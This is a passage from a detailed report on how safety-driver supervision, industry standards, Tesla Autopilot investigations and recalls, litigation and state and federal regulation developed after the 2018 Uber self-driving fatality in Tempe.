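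Krafcik and Mobileye both addressed whether their software would have detected her. Even a company that believed its software was better than Uber's had to ask whether its safety drivers were watching the road, because the drivers were there for the cases the software got wrong.

### Two people in the car

The NTSB found that by November 2019 every developer testing in Pennsylvania had two operators in each car. This went beyond the state's guidance, which allowed a single operator with extra training even at higher speeds.

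This is good evidence of a norm, though only six developers were testing in the state, and weaker evidence that the Tempe death created it. The NTSB did not report how many operators those companies used per car before March 2018, and Jonathan Barentine, a former Uber trainer, recalled that developers generally moved to one operator only when their software was more mature. If he is right, Uber had abandoned an existing practice, and the crash made other companies slower to do the same.

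Toyota (2020) gave more detail in its safety self-assessment of March 2020, by which time it had resumed testing on public roads. The company required at least two people in the car, a safety driver and a software technician. The technician monitored the system, told the driver about anything irregular and helped the driver keep track of the car's surroundings. New drivers had 168 hours of training, not much more than the three weeks Uber had required before the crash.

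Toyota's limits on the car were probably more important than the extra hours. A separate safety system, with its own code and hardware, capped how sharply the car could steer, brake and accelerate. Toyota also tested only in daylight and avoided bad weather. It measured how quickly its safety drivers responded under different conditions and set operating limits that left them time to take over, whereas Uber had assumed that its operator could catch whatever the software missed. These details come from Toyota, which does not say in its account which of the measures predated the Tempe crash.

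### The standards

A committee of SAE International, which defines the levels of driving automation, issued a guideline for this kind of testing, J3018, in March 2015, three years before Herzberg died. It covered training and overseeing operators, choosing routes, moving gradually to harder roads and deciding when to end automated driving. It set no performance criteria, and no company had to follow it.

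The next effort came from the companies themselves. In April 2019 they formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019) names Toyota, GM and Ford among the members. They chose safety drivers as their first subject. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) came out the week before the NTSB adopted its Tempe report. Its main recommendations are these:

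- Hire people with at least three years' driving experience, no serious traffic violations in the past three years, and a clean drug test. Look for candidates who expect the system to fail.
- Train them in the classroom, then on a closed course where instructors deliberately introduce faults, then under supervision on public roads. Test them at each stage and again periodically.
- Put at least two people in the car during early-stage testing, with a clear division of labour.
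- Give them a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, and set a written limit on working hours.
- Ban personal electronic devices while the car is driving itself.
- Monitor the driver's attention, preferably with real-time warnings. A company without such warnings should review its recordings periodically.

Uber's written policies already covered much of this before the crash. The recommendations that might have changed the outcome were to put a second person in the car and to monitor the operator's attention. Periodic review would have helped only if someone had watched earlier footage of Vasquez or of the other operators who used their phones.

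By then Uber, whose car had killed someone, had stricter rules than the consortium recommended. Uber limited its operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. The consortium let each company set its own maximum and pointed to federal limits for pilots, truck drivers and railway workers, which range from eight to 12 hours. Uber also monitored operators' attention in real time, while the consortium accepted later review as an alternative. Some loosening was likely, since an industry-wide document has to suit many companies.

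The recommendation on crews also has a gap. The consortium acknowledged that a driver's attention is more likely to wander as the software improves, yet it recommended a second person only for early-stage testing, and each developer decides when that stage ends. A company could therefore remove the second person just as the first was finding it harder to pay attention, as Uber had done in 2017. The consortium said that monitoring the driver may become more important later on. That is reasonable if the monitoring works in real time, but much less so if someone just reviews videos.

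SAE International revised J3018 in September 2019 and again in December 2020. The second revision, *J3018* (2020), added the consortium's material on test drivers and raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice, though compliance remained voluntary. J3018 covers drivers who sit in the car with a steering wheel and pedals, and excludes remote driving.

UL 4600 covers a later stage, when a company wants to run its cars with nobody ready to take over. UL, a product-safety organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, developed the standard with Edge Case Research, a safety company. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a self-driving car, the argument has to cover the risk analysis, how the company designed the system and the evidence that the automation works.

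UL 4600 was still going through approval when the NTSB finished its Tempe report, and the board noted that the standard was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes. It would therefore have done little for Uber's programme in 2018. The standard is useful because it makes a company write down what its claim of safety depends on. Toyota described its safety driver as a key part of its safety case. A company that reasons this way cannot remove the driver without finding other evidence that the car can safely handle every problem the driver was there to catch.

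### Whether voluntary standards matter

The front page of the consortium's document states that its use is "entirely voluntary". Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that rules of this kind leave companies free to do as they like. In *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), he told Congress that existing regulations put no meaningful limits on development and that companies had significant incentives to cut corners. A few months earlier, in SAE Update (2023), he had suggested that the industry might publicly pledge to follow its own standards, naming J3018 for road tests and UL 4600 for cars without a driver. This suggests that the industry had probably not yet made such a pledge.

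Some evidence suggests that companies adopted the practice on safety drivers. All members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium were to support it in their operations, according to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019). Toyota said in its self-assessment that it followed both that practice and J3018. In December 2021 the consortium announced that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited how Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. An outside audit is stronger evidence than a company's own statement. Waymo and Uber joined the consortium only in February 2023, more than three years after it published the practice, and Uber had sold its self-driving division by then.

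Defenders of voluntary standards reply that courts and regulators can use them as a benchmark. The consortium suggested that states use its document to draw up questions for companies, and said that companies should answer with detailed documentation. In a hearing before the Kansas Legislature (2022), a witness went further and proposed a law requiring developers to certify that they complied with J3018 and had an effective safety management system. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group, similarly lists what an applicant should have to show, including that officials can inspect the functions on which lives depend.

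Legislators can require compliance with an existing standard much more easily than they can write a new one, and an American court can treat an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. But somebody with authority has to take that step. Without a regulator or a court behind it, a standard mostly helps companies that already want to be careful. J3018 was available throughout the period when Uber cut its crews and left its cabin videos unwatched. Uber then settled with Herzberg's family, so no civil court ruled in their case on whether its testing had fallen short of the guideline.

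### Taking the driver out

Most developers were settling on two people per car, but Waymo was working towards cars without safety drivers. It began carrying some passengers in Arizona without them in 2017, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. In May 2018, when Uber closed its Arizona operation, Associated Press' *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (2018) reported that Waymo was preparing a ride service there with no human to take control. California had changed its rules on 2 April, 15 days after the Tempe crash, to allow remote monitoring in place of a safety driver, as Brookings' *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S* notes. Neither Waymo nor California concluded from the Tempe death that a test car must always have a person at the wheel.

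Waymo saw human drivers as part of the problem. Google had reached that conclusion in 2013 from videos of its test drivers sleeping, and a crash in the autumn of 2018 gave Waymo another example. A test driver reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, and his response contributed to a different one. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) called this the type of situation that self-driving cars can prevent. One crash cannot show that the software is safer overall, and Waymo had a reason to describe the crash this way because it was keen to remove drivers. The crash does show that a safety driver can cause harm by intervening as well as by failing to intervene.

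Removing safety drivers still took years. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that Waymo had not yet used its California permit to test without a driver. The pandemic then gave companies another reason to test without drivers. In the spring of 2020 Argo, Aurora and Cruise suspended road testing, while Waymo went ahead with some of its driverless programmes, according to The Robot Report. By January 2026 anyone could hail a fully driverless car in cities such as San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Progressive Policy Institute, 2026) names Waymo and Zoox among the companies offering the rides.

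Mileage alone cannot justify the change. The Senate Commerce Committee has cited an industry count of more than 145 million autonomous miles. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary traffic would produce one or two deaths over that distance. A fleet about as safe as human drivers could easily have none or three by chance. Injuries and lesser crashes are more common and so give a better early comparison, but a company also has to explain why its cars should be safe in situations they have not yet met, which is the purpose of a safety case.

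Driverless cars can still get help from people. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a best practice for remote assistance that the consortium published in 2023. A remote assistant advises the car, whereas a remote driver controls it. If construction equipment blocks a lane, for instance, the car can send sensor data to a person who helps it decide what to do. The practice covers the events that should trigger a request for help, the possible responses and the training of remote assistants.

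Remote assistance works when a car's software can detect that the car is stuck. A safety driver has the harder job of noticing errors the software has not detected. In Tempe, Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to consult anybody. A company that replaces safety drivers with remote assistants therefore needs software that rarely makes undetected errors, because there is no longer a driver to catch them.

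### Tesla's observers

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it had about a dozen Model Y cars on the road, each with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch for trouble. The employee had no steering wheel or brake pedal in front of them. Uber's old two-person crews had also included someone in the driver's seat who could drive the car.

An observer in that seat is not a test driver by the consortium's definition, which it took from J3018. It requires someone who can respond to unexpected behaviour by using the brake, accelerator and steering inside the car. Tesla was also carrying passengers by then, so it could argue that rules for prototype tests did not apply. The arrangements differ most in who can act, and how soon:

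| | Two-person test crew | Tesla's service with an observer | Driverless car with remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at the wheel and pedals | Yes | No | No |
| Someone in the car to watch the road | Yes | Yes | No |
| A second person to share the work | Yes | No | No |
| When a human steps in | On seeing a hazard | On seeing a hazard, but without a driver's controls | When the car asks for help |
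| Industry guidance on that person's job | J3018 and the 2019 practice | Neither fits | The 2023 practice |

The consortium's rules on breaks, phones and attention would suit Tesla's observers, since watching a car from the passenger seat is at least as monotonous as watching it from behind the wheel. The rules don't apply to a driverless car, which has no safety driver or observer. The company's emergency plans matter more in that case, because no employee is there to help an injured person or speak to the police.

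Videos from the first days of Tesla's service showed cars making serious mistakes. In one, a car signalling left in a turning lane abandoned the turn halfway through and drove into an oncoming lane. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025), which collected several of these clips, is openly scornful of Elon Musk. The clips show that the cars still needed supervision and that Tesla had chosen a weak form of it, but they don't show how often such errors occurred. NHTSA, which does not approve vehicles in advance, said it had asked Tesla for information.

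Tesla later began to withdraw the observers too. Until then, its service had still shared one feature with the test crews of 2019, a person in the car whose job was to watch the road. Under federal law, Tesla could decide for itself when its software was ready to run without one.

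## The Tesla crash in Mountain View and the slow change in driver assistance

People who used Autopilot had a safety driver's job without the training or supervision. One of them had died in 2016, and six months before the Mountain View crash the NTSB had told carmakers what to change. Uber rebuilt its testing within nine months of the Tempe death, but Tesla took more than six years after the NTSB's recommendations to recall Autopilot over the weakness they described.

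### Williston and the 2017 recommendations

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and the 40-year-old driver died. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing in front of it.

Autopilot monitored drivers by sensing the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB found that it was active for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the man's hands for a total of 25 seconds. Seven times it displayed a message to hold the wheel, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. A brief touch was enough to reset the warnings. The NTSB called steering force a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking up.

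The Tesla driver was also using Autopilot on a road it was not meant for. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was for highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Vehicles could cross this highway at junctions, but the software treated it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed up to 90 mph. The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation, and it listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor.

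In September 2017 the NTSB addressed recommendations to six carmakers with similar systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. It recommended that they stop the systems from working in conditions they were not designed for, and that they find a better way to sense whether the driver was paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had followed the first recommendation.

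Tesla had already tightened its warnings in a September 2016 software update. Before the Williston crash, a driver going faster than 45 mph could keep their hands off the wheel for one to five minutes before the first warning. The update set this at three minutes behind another car and two minutes on an open road. After three rounds of warnings, Autosteer shut off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. This was an improvement, but a car at 74 mph travels almost two and a half miles in two minutes, and the system still monitored only the driver's hands.

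By August 2019 the other five carmakers had replied to the NTSB, which rated their responses acceptable. Tesla had not replied, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). The replies described existing systems and plans to improve them, and writing one took much less work than redesigning a car. But without a reply from Tesla, the NTSB had no explanation of why the company thought its approach was good enough.

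The same NTSB report concerned a crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018, two months before Mountain View. A man was commuting in his Tesla on Autopilot with a coffee and a bagel, one hand resting on his knee and touching the bottom of the wheel. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla sped up towards the 80 mph he had set and hit the fire truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. In 29 minutes of Autopilot, the car had detected his hands for 78 seconds. At low speeds, the software allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel before warning the driver. Tesla had cut this to two minutes by the time the report came out.

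### The crash in Mountain View

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving south on US Highway 101 on the morning of 23 March 2018. He was in a carpool lane beside a left exit lane. Where the two lanes split, a wedge of paved road opened between them, ending at a concrete barrier. Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane and into the wedge. At about 71 mph, the car hit the crash attenuator, a device on the end of the barrier meant to crumple and absorb an impact.

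Another driver had wrecked the attenuator 11 days before Huang's crash and survived without major injuries, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. The NTSB cited the contrast between the two crashes as evidence of what a working attenuator does. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department had systemic problems repairing such equipment on time. Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working, according to coverage of the findings in The Almanac, a local newspaper.

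In February 2020, the NTSB announced that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the wedge because of the system's limitations, together with Huang's failure to respond. It said he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the automation. It also said that Tesla's ineffective monitoring had made his inattention easier. The NTSB listed the car's steering first in this finding, whereas in Tempe it had named only the operator's conduct as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors.

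Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* (2020) reported that investigators also accused federal regulators of a "lack of leadership" on partly automated cars. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reported that the board issued nine new recommendations to NHTSA, the federal workplace safety agency, SAE International and phone makers including Apple. The board asked NHTSA to examine Autopilot for defects, develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE, and then require such monitoring.

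California acted sooner than Tesla or NHTSA. During its investigation, the NTSB recommended that the state repair barriers faster, and by the February hearing it had rated the state's response acceptable, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. Replacing barriers faster was a much smaller job than redesigning Autopilot, and the state had no product to defend.

### What Tesla told the public

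A company that takes part in an NTSB investigation as a "party" supplies technical staff and agrees not to release information about the crash without permission. The NTSB needs this help. After the Williston crash, it had to rely on Tesla and its proprietary software to read the car's data, because no commercial tool could. Tesla signed the party agreement for the Mountain View investigation but was no longer a party within three weeks of the crash.

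Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) reports that Tesla published a post on 27 March that attributed the severity of the crash to the damaged barrier and said the company would share no more details until the investigation was over. Three days later, late on a Friday night, Tesla published a second post, which confirmed that Autopilot had been on and said the car had not detected Huang's hands in the six seconds before the crash. An NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy.

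The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, telephoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on 6 April to explain the rules. Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party to the investigation. Four days later, Tesla said in a statement that the crash could only have happened if Huang "was not paying attention to the road". Sumwalt removed Tesla from the investigation on 11 April. In his letter confirming the removal (NTSB, 2018), he described the statement as incomplete and said that it speculated about the cause. Tesla told the public that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that the company did so to pre-empt its removal.

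Tesla's complaint about delay was reasonable. It said an agreement that kept information from the public for over a year was unacceptable, and the NTSB's findings came 23 months after the crash. A company should not wait that long to warn other drivers about a fault that threatens them. But Tesla's statements were mostly about Huang and the barrier, and they did not warn owners that Autopilot might steer towards a barrier where a highway splits.

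Much of what Tesla said turned out to be right. The barrier did make the crash worse, and Huang probably was distracted. The problem was how Tesla presented the facts. The April statement said the car had given Huang "multiple warnings" to pay attention, whereas the March post had said those warnings came earlier in the drive. Electrek, an electric-car news site, reported that Tesla's first post said Autopilot had handled that section of highway without problems. Two weeks later, Tesla said Huang had told his family that Autopilot was unreliable in that exact location.

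Tesla used this last point against Huang, and it does make his inattention harder to excuse. But it is also evidence against Tesla, because if Huang had encountered the fault at the same spot before, as his family's account suggests, then Autopilot had a repeatable error on a busy highway and he could still turn it on there.

### NHTSA changes its mind

In June 2020 NHTSA replied by letter to the NTSB's recommendations (NHTSA, 2020). It said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. It also said that systems like Autopilot needed an attentive driver, and that it would continue researching how to keep drivers engaged. It called verifying that carmakers confined their systems to suitable conditions "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical".

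This argument had some merit. Federal standards have to be objective and practicable, driver assistance systems differed a great deal, and carmakers could change them overnight with a software update. But NHTSA could investigate a defect without a new standard, by examining crashes to determine whether Autopilot's design posed an unreasonable risk, as the NTSB had proposed.

It began to do so 14 months later, on 13 August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. That October the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk, objecting that Tesla was letting drivers request a trial version of Full Self-Driving, an extension of Autopilot, without first addressing the "design shortcomings" behind the fatal crashes (Insurance Journal, 2021). Tesla had still not answered the recommendations from 2017 (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to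 limit where Autopilot can operate*).

NHTSA's investigators reviewed 956 crashes, some of them reported under the agency's Standing General Order. They excluded about half, because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, the data were too thin or the crash was unrelated. That left 467. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts these into three groups:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
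- In 145, the car left a slippery road, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually by nudging the wheel, and the car drifted off the road.

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 crashes in that group, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these figures:

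| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 percent of the crashes where investigators could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Many of these drivers had been meeting Autopilot's requirement to keep their hands on the wheel.

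Inattentive drivers are more likely to crash, so they are overrepresented in any collection of crashes, and these figures do not show how often Autopilot's users stop paying attention. NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers is better evidence that the design mattered. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while rival systems allowed the adjustment and resumed steering afterwards. The Culver City driver had noticed this in 2018. He told investigators that he touched the wheel lightly because Autopilot sometimes disengaged when he held it.

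The same kind of crash kept happening. In March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver in a crash that closely resembled Williston. In July 2023, another had a fatal collision with a turning tractor-trailer in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the Warrenton crash. The NTSB had found much the same about Williston when it asked for better monitoring in 2017, almost six years before the Warrenton crash.

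### The recall and whether it worked

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, nearly every one it had built with Autopilot for the US market. It did so "while not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis, in order to settle the investigation. The recall was a software update that cars downloaded over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of a stalk, so that an accidental nudge of the wheel turns off the speed control as well as the steering and the driver notices
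- stricter checks on attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension from Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in two of the models

The NTSB's first request in 2017 had been to confine Autopilot to the highways it was meant for. The update instead added checks for drivers who used the system elsewhere.

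On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across all three groups. That number means little without the distance the cars had driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update.

The agency's other concerns did not depend on crash counts. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving. NHTSA's test centre also compared the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. A camera can see where a driver is looking, which a sensor in the steering column cannot, so it comes closer to what the NTSB wanted. But the test suggests that drivers whose cars have no camera, or who cover it, may get their first warning no sooner than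 before the recall.

By late January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could match that rate. Because software updates can easily reach every car, it is harder to justify the years Tesla took to send a better update.

Ford had this problem too. Two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involved Fords using partial automation. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, updated in April 2026, lists limits in driver monitoring and gaps in oversight among the issues in both. Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the 2017 recommendations. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says there are still no performance standards for driver monitoring, so each carmaker decides how closely to monitor drivers.

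### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argues that the driver is responsible. Its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and never to depend on Autopilot to choose a safe path, and its cars display part of this warning on the screen. Sometimes the driver is to blame. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

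The argument is weaker where a driver merely stopped paying attention. Automation complacency is predictable, and carmakers can often design against mistakes they can foresee. The driver and the carmaker can also share responsibility. Tesla should have built a car that could detect when Huang wasn't watching the road, even though he should have been watching it.

Tesla also argues that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. In 2018 it said the US government had found a 40 percent fall in crash rates. Some safety experts called this a misleading reading of NHTSA's data. In 2019 Tesla cited its own quarterly reports as evidence that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance" (Levin and Beene, 2019, *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash*).

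NHTSA found that Tesla does not know about every crash involving its cars. The cars send crash data over the mobile network, mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and the data may not arrive if a car has no signal or the crash breaks its antenna. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If Tesla's figures are compared with national totals of police-reported crashes, its cars could therefore look more than five times safer just because its figures leave out more crashes.

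This objection matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with Autopilot on and off, because Tesla would miss crashes in both groups. But drivers are supposed to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so the miles driven with Autopilot would look safer even if it did nothing to prevent crashes. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather, the age of the car and the driver.

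Even if such a comparison showed that Autopilot reduces crashes overall, the system could still have a defect that kills people. The NTSB and NHTSA were asking for better checks on drivers, which would not have required Tesla to give up whatever benefits Autopilot has.

### Juries and the Autopilot name

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site relaying American coverage.

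Tesla's argument about driver responsibility is weaker here because Benavides was a bystander who, like Elaine Herzberg, had not agreed to rely on automation. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla partly liable.

In July 2026, with the case before a federal appeals court, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on the figures above. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. That worry is fair when a company could not have foreseen the harm, but Tesla had received the NTSB's recommendations 19 months before McGee crashed. A Florida bill to limit carmakers' liability for driver assistance stalled in committee in March 2026.

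Tesla has also settled some cases before they reached a jury. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one such settlement in September 2026. A settlement can compensate a family, but it leaves no ruling on whether the design was at fault.

Other cases concern what Tesla told its customers. California regulators accused it of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving by implying that the cars could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the Autopilot name by not objecting to it for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*, a repost of a WIRED article. Such approval would not change whether buyers were misled, though it might be a reason to treat Tesla leniently.

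NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" could mislead drivers. It wrote that the name suggests the driver is not in control, whereas rivals prefer words such as "assist" and "team". But better monitoring would probably have improved safety more than a better name. The Culver City driver told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself, but he still hit the fire truck. By Tesla's account, Huang knew the system was not perfect.

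Buyers who say Tesla deceived them about self-driving have found it hard to sue as a group. Tesla argued that there was no evidence that all of them had seen the disputed statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The federal appeals court for the western states then broke up the class action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. The ruling makes such claims more expensive to bring, because each buyer may now have to show what they saw and relied on.

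## How state and federal regulators responded

On 26 March 2018, eight days after the fatal crash, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's permission to test self-driving cars. He did not change the testing rules, so other companies could still test as Uber had, with one person in the car and no plan for keeping that person alert.

For the next eight years, regulators mostly acted against one company or one fault at a time. General rules came slowly, although Pennsylvania wrote some within four months. The federal government has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but it still does not review a company's safety plans before its cars go onto public roads.

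### Three states

In its Tempe report of November 2019, the NTSB compared Arizona with two states that asked more of developers:

| | Arizona | Pennsylvania | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules at the time of the crash | No application needed | No guidance on testing | Permit required, under rules adopted in 2014 |
| Testing with a person in the car, late 2019 | Ordinary traffic law only | Voluntary permit | Compulsory permit |
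| What an applicant had to cover | Nothing | Operator training, fatigue, inattention, and what happens when the system disengages | Operator training, earlier testing in controlled conditions, reports of crashes and disengagements |
| Testing with nobody in the car, late 2019 | A written statement that the state did not verify | Not allowed | A separate permit with stricter conditions |

In October 2018 Ducey set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and help the state develop policy. A year later Arizona still had not changed its requirements for testing. The NTSB (2019) recommended that the state require developers to apply for a permit to test and to include a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that a group of experts evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. A spokesman for Ducey said the state would review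 the recommendations, according to Arizona Public Radio (2019).

In March 2021 Arizona moved from governors' orders to a statute, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), but the law did not create the expert review. In a September 2025 presentation, the state's transportation department, Arizona DOT (2025), named Aurora, Gatik, Stack and Waymo as companies in the field. It listed "enhanced data collection" among its next steps and asked which data would be valuable. The question is sensible, but it came more than seven years after Elaine Herzberg's death.

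Pennsylvania had more reason than most states to study the crash, because Uber's self-driving division was based in Pittsburgh and tested there. A state task force had been working on policy since June 2016 but had not issued any guidance on testing before the crash. It published guidance in July 2018, and its members told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber's way of testing had significantly influenced that guidance.

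The rule on crews shows the influence most clearly. Companies testing above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training. Uber had been testing at 45 mph with one operator. The training option weakened the rule, given the research on complacency, but by late 2019 no developer in the state was relying on it.

Pennsylvania officials also reviewed applications from six developers and asked all six for more documents or explanations before approving any of them. These included two companies that had submitted the safety self-assessments they wrote for NHTSA. This is evidence that a review can find gaps, although the NTSB did not describe the gaps or report whether any company changed its testing to fill them.

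Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but the state's transportation department told the NTSB that companies wanted one as a stamp of approval. Uber obtained one before it returned to the road in December 2018. Such an incentive works best on companies that care about a regulator's good opinion. In 2022 Pennsylvania passed Act 130, which made authorisation compulsory but dropped the requirement for a human driver, allowing cars to operate with nobody inside.

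The crash had less influence on California's rules. The state had drafted its regulations for driverless testing before Herzberg died, and they took effect two weeks after her death. They required continuous remote monitoring of each car and extensive earlier testing in controlled conditions that closely resembled where the car would drive. By January 2019 the state had approved only Waymo for driverless testing.

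A state that requires permits can also suspend them, as California did in 2023 with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. A California law that took effect in July 2026 added a smaller penalty. It lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to ticket.

The NTSB avoided presenting either state as a model. It knew of no comprehensive study comparing how state rules affected safety, and in June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to tell its members about the Tempe crash and encourage them to review applications. The NTSB closed that recommendation in December 2020, but it still states in its current summary of its investigations that many states lack such requirements.

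### The NTSB's request to NHTSA

Because companies could choose where to test, the NTSB also wanted a federal minimum. In 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require every company testing a self-driving prototype on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether each assessment included appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the safety driver.

The case rested partly on how few companies had volunteered. Only 16 companies had submitted a self-assessment, so at least 46 of the 62 companies with California testing permits had not. Some of those companies may have been testing very little, but the public cannot learn much about the industry from a voluntary system that misses about three-quarters of the developers in one state.

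Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the NTSB, mocked NHTSA's policy document, subtitled "A Vision for Safety", as "a vision for lax safety". Nation Thailand also reported NHTSA's reply that every vehicle on the road needed a fully attentive operator at all times. This was true of the cars then on sale, but it did not answer her criticism, because Uber's car had needed an attentive operator and Uber had done too little to ensure that it had one.

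NHTSA (2020) declined to adopt either recommendation in a letter of 6 March. James Owens, its acting administrator, wrote that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said NHTSA would reconsider when there was more consensus. He asked the NTSB to record the letter as an acceptable response.

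That was a fair objection to assessing the software. But the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to check how companies monitored their safety drivers, and Pennsylvania was already asking companies about that.

The NTSB (2021) repeated its argument when NHTSA invited comments on a possible safety framework. NHTSA still listed both recommendations as open in June 2026, six and a half years after the NTSB made them. The NTSB now says the self-assessments have "a very limited benefit" because many lack meaningful technical information. In April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division, the NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber finish building a safety management system.

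### Congress

When Herzberg died, Congress was considering two bills that would have required companies to submit safety documents to NHTSA. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. But the House bill would also have barred NHTSA from making companies wait for a review of those documents before testing or selling their cars.

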